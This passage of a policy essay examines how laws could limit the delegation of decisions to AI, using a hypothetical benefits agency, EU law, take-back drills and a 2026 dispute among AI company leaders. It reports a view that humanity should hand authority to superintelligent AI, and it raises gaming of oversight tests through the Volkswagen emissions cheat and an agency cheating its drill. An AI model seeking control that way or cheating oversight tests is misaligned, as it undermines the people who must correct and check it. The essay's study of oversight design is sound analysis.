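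China's public wording was broader. According to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping said that the two countries should prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden was narrower and clearer. It affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that decision is at least easy to recognise.

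European law reserves some civilian decisions for humans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A European claims agency would therefore need a law that lets it refuse claims automatically and protects claimants.

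Article 22 could have been easy to evade, because an organisation can ask an employee to sign whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's credit. It ruled that producing an automated score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend, even though the bank formally makes the lending decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

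Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits are high-risk under the Act. The Act does not generally require a human to make the decision. It comes closest with systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An agency that plans to rely on Article 14 would need to check which date now applies.

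Reserving a function for humans makes sense when people object to a machine deciding at all, since no safeguard can meet that objection. It fails when the human only signs off on what the machine has decided. And because the list of reserved functions stays the same while machines improve, people may go on making decisions that a machine would make better.

### Limiting the share or the pace

A regulator could instead limit the share of decisions that an organisation delegates. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, such a limit prevents people from becoming completely dependent, rather than only slowing their loss of skill. With Δ = 2, someone who never delegates more than 20 percent of tasks keeps at least two thirds of full skill in the long run, while someone who always delegates 80 percent keeps only 11 percent.

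The nearest existing rule is in aviation, although it sets a minimum number of flights rather than a share of them. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The Federal Aviation Administration has also issued an alert, which Park and colleagues cite as a precedent, recommending that airlines have pilots fly by hand more often in quiet phases of flight.

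A share of decisions is only meaningful if everyone agrees on what counts as one decision. Suppose the claims agency's officers decide 20,000 claims a year and the system decides 80,000, and the agency then has the system recheck 60,000 existing recipients every month. The rechecks add 720,000 decisions a year, so the officers' share falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, although they do the same work as before. To get back to 20 percent at their usual speed, the agency would need 164 officers, far more than it had before it bought the system. But if the law doesn't count rechecks, the agency can hand over some of its most serious decisions, such as stopping a payment, without limit.

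A limit on pace restricts how much an organisation can hand over each year. Employment law already slows some handovers. The US WARN Act requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whether or not a machine is taking over the work. A stricter rule might limit the claims agency to delegating 10,000 more claims each year, so that it could find faults before it depended completely on the system.

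Huang and Vishnoi's model gives limited support to slowing down. When reliance grows more slowly, people who are less skilled than the AI have more time to practise, and fewer of them end up dependent. But people who are more skilled than the AI are worse off, because they also take longer to stop relying on a tool that does worse than they would.

A pace limit only delays full delegation unless someone uses the extra time to change the plan. At 10,000 claims a year, the agency would delegate everything within ten years. It could also lose control faster than it delegated, because good officers might leave early once they knew their jobs would end, and few people would want to train for such a job.

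Some proposals would slow AI development instead. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, for AI companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace of development, with outside evaluators who have "ongoing, employee-like access" to the companies. This would give every institution more time, but it would not affect how quickly an agency hands its work to systems it can already buy.

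### Testing whether people can take the work back

The remaining option is to let an organisation delegate as much as it likes, as long as people could still do the work if they had to. The regulator would measure how long people took to resume the work, how many cases piled up in the meantime, and how often they decided correctly.

Banks in the EU already face a similar rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep and test plans for leaving an outside technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank can comply by switching to another supplier. If an agency replaced one AI system with another, it would show that it didn't depend on a particular company, but its staff might still be unable to decide a claim. A take-back rule for delegation therefore has to specify that people do the work.

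Suppose the claims agency's system fails and the director withdraws it. The agency needs 100 officers to decide the 8,333 claims that arrive each month. Each experienced officer can train two recruits at a time while deciding claims at half speed. If training takes three months, a reserve of 20 officers grows to 60 after three months and 100 after six. During those six months 50,000 claims arrive and the officers decide 15,000, so 35,000 people are waiting when the agency is back at full strength.

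A reserve of only four officers, enough to review the 10,000 most doubtful decisions each year, would take nine months to rebuild the service and leave 68,000 people waiting. Both reserves could eventually take the work back, so both would satisfy a rule that required only that ability. A useful rule needs numerical limits. For example, it could require that no more than 40,000 claims be waiting when the agency is fully staffed again, and that officers decide at least 95 percent of claims correctly.

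The agency could measure what it needs in a yearly drill. For one month it would switch the system off for a random tenth of claims, bring in a few recruits and record how quickly they learned. An outside panel would check a sample of the decisions. The drill would not show exactly how a real withdrawal would go, but it would replace the assumption of three months' training with an observation. The smallest reserve that keeps the queue within 40,000 depends heavily on that figure:

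| Time to train a recruit | Officers the agency must keep | Claims it may delegate | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25 | 75,000 | $3.75 million |
| 3 months | 16 | 84,000 | $4.2 million |
| 2 months | 7 | 93,000 | $4.65 million |

These figures assume that the reserve decides a random selection of claims and that suitable recruits are available. A cautious regulator would add a margin, since two resignations would badly weaken a reserve of seven.

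The drill would do little to keep anyone in practice. In simulations by Park and colleagues, with an AI at 0.90, people whose AI was unavailable 5 percent of the time kept 16 percent of their skill, compared with 13 percent for people whose AI never failed. So the agency would still need officers who decide claims all year.

A take-back rule can also fail because nobody decides to resume the work, even when people are able to. A finance minister who has already spent the savings may keep a faulty system running even though a trained reserve is ready to take over. The rule therefore needs a trigger, such as a rate of wrong refusals above which the agency must withdraw the system.

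### The law that brought in the catalytic converter

Judging by the table, a strict limit could preserve more of the benefit than it seems to allow. If the agency halved its training time from four months to two, it could delegate 18,000 more claims without breaking the rule. The limit gives it a reason to look for better ways to train people, much as American law once gave carmakers a reason to clean up exhaust.

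The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers had no way to do this in mass production, and they faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that didn't comply. The catalytic converter made it possible by passing exhaust over metals such as platinum so that the carbon monoxide and fuel finished burning.

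The strict limit worked, but late and with help from a change in the fuel. The engineer Eugene Houdry had already patented a converter for cars in the 1950s, before the law, but the lead in petrol quickly ruined the catalyst. Regulators therefore also had to make filling stations sell unleaded petrol, which they did from 1974. Carmakers won a one-year delay, but the temporary standards were strict enough that most 1975 models had converters. Congress granted further delays, and cars didn't meet the original standards for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel until around 1980 and 1981. They didn't meet the target for nitrogen oxides until the 1990s.

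Strict limits do not always lead to the inventions needed to meet them. In 1990 California required that 2 percent of the cars sold by large manufacturers in 1998 produce no emissions, rising to 10 percent in 2003. Batteries were still too heavy and expensive, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets.

Something similar could happen with delegation if the limit applies to a loss that people can reduce without delegating less, such as recovery time. An agency under pressure to shorten its recovery time could write better manuals, keep former officers on call, or build a simulator from old claims. It could also train recruits with an AI tutor like the one that spared the Turkish students most of their loss, though the tutor would have to run on a system that the agency could still use after withdrawing the one it had delegated to.

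By contrast, a cap on the number of delegated claims would give the agency no reason to adopt these inventions, because it would hit the same cap however well prepared its officers were. The cap would limit delegation itself rather than the loss of control, like limiting driving instead of exhaust. No invention can let officers make a decision they have handed over, so if that is the loss people care about, the regulator has to reserve the function for officers and give up the benefit of delegating it.

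The catalytic converter let people drive without the smog but did nothing about warming, since it turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide. Similarly, a perfect simulator would protect the agency's ability to take claims back, but the state would still become less dependent on its officials.

A standard also needs a test that is hard to cheat. Regulators measured exhaust in grams per mile on a fixed laboratory cycle, which made the rule easy to enforce but eventually also easy to cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the test and cut emissions only while it ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An agency that knew the date of its drill could cheat similarly by borrowing experienced officers for the month, so the regulator should choose the date and the officers.

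### Who may set the limit

In November 2026, leaders of the companies that build AI systems, and know most about what they can do, argued in public about how much control people should hand over. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

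Rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei rejected Axios's account of his views. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his reply that it is "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human control without substantially changing what they built. Axios stood by its report. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free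 will’*, adds that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's criticism.

Amodei's main defence was that governing society is different from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sound at the extremes, but it doesn't settle the case of the claims agency. Refusing one claim under clear rules looks like a task, but deciding 100,000 claims a year looks a good deal like governing, because those decisions determine what counts as being too ill to work. The same system does both, and an agency could move from one to the other without signing a new contract.

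Both sides say that people should remain in charge, so they are closer in principle than their slogans suggest. None of these statements specifies how many decisions people should keep or how anyone would check. The companies also all profit when customers delegate more, and they delegate a great deal themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was already writing over 90 percent of the company's code in September. Amodei has said that AI may need limits on how far it can develop its own successors, which is a useful warning from someone in a position to know. But legislatures should weigh a company's view of the right limit as evidence rather than adopt it as the limit.

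The argument for having a legislature set the limit is that claimants lose some control when the agency delegates. They can vote for the legislators who write the agency's rules, but they can't vote for an AI company's board. A national legislature can't easily bind other countries, though. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, remain on common rules. This matters more for banks and armies, whose foreign rivals may delegate more, than for benefit claims, which nobody can take to a foreign agency.

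Whoever sets the limit will need staff to enforce it, and those staff will be tempted to delegate too. Suppose a regulator supervises 500 agencies that each submit 1,000 decisions from their yearly drills, and an inspector can read 2,000 decisions a year. Reading them all would take 250 inspectors, so the regulator would probably buy an AI system to do it. If that system made the same mistakes as the agencies' systems, it would approve decisions that people should have questioned, and nobody at the regulator would know.

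The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a future in which "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A regulator that can't follow its own inspections would be an early example of this.

It can avoid this with only five inspectors, who would read 20 randomly chosen decisions from each agency. If they investigated every agency where they found three or more mistakes, they would catch about 79 percent of the agencies whose officers get 20 percent of claims wrong. They would also needlessly investigate about 8 percent of the agencies whose officers get 5 percent wrong. An AI system could still read the other 490,000 decisions and suggest where else to look.

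The regulator itself should also have to pass a take-back test, run by a body it doesn't control, such as a national audit office. Only the legislature should be able to loosen a limit, and it should do so by public vote. Legislators may ask an AI system to draft the bill and explain the drill results, so even this vote could become a formality. They would be better able to refuse bad advice if a few of their own staff had recently read some claims.
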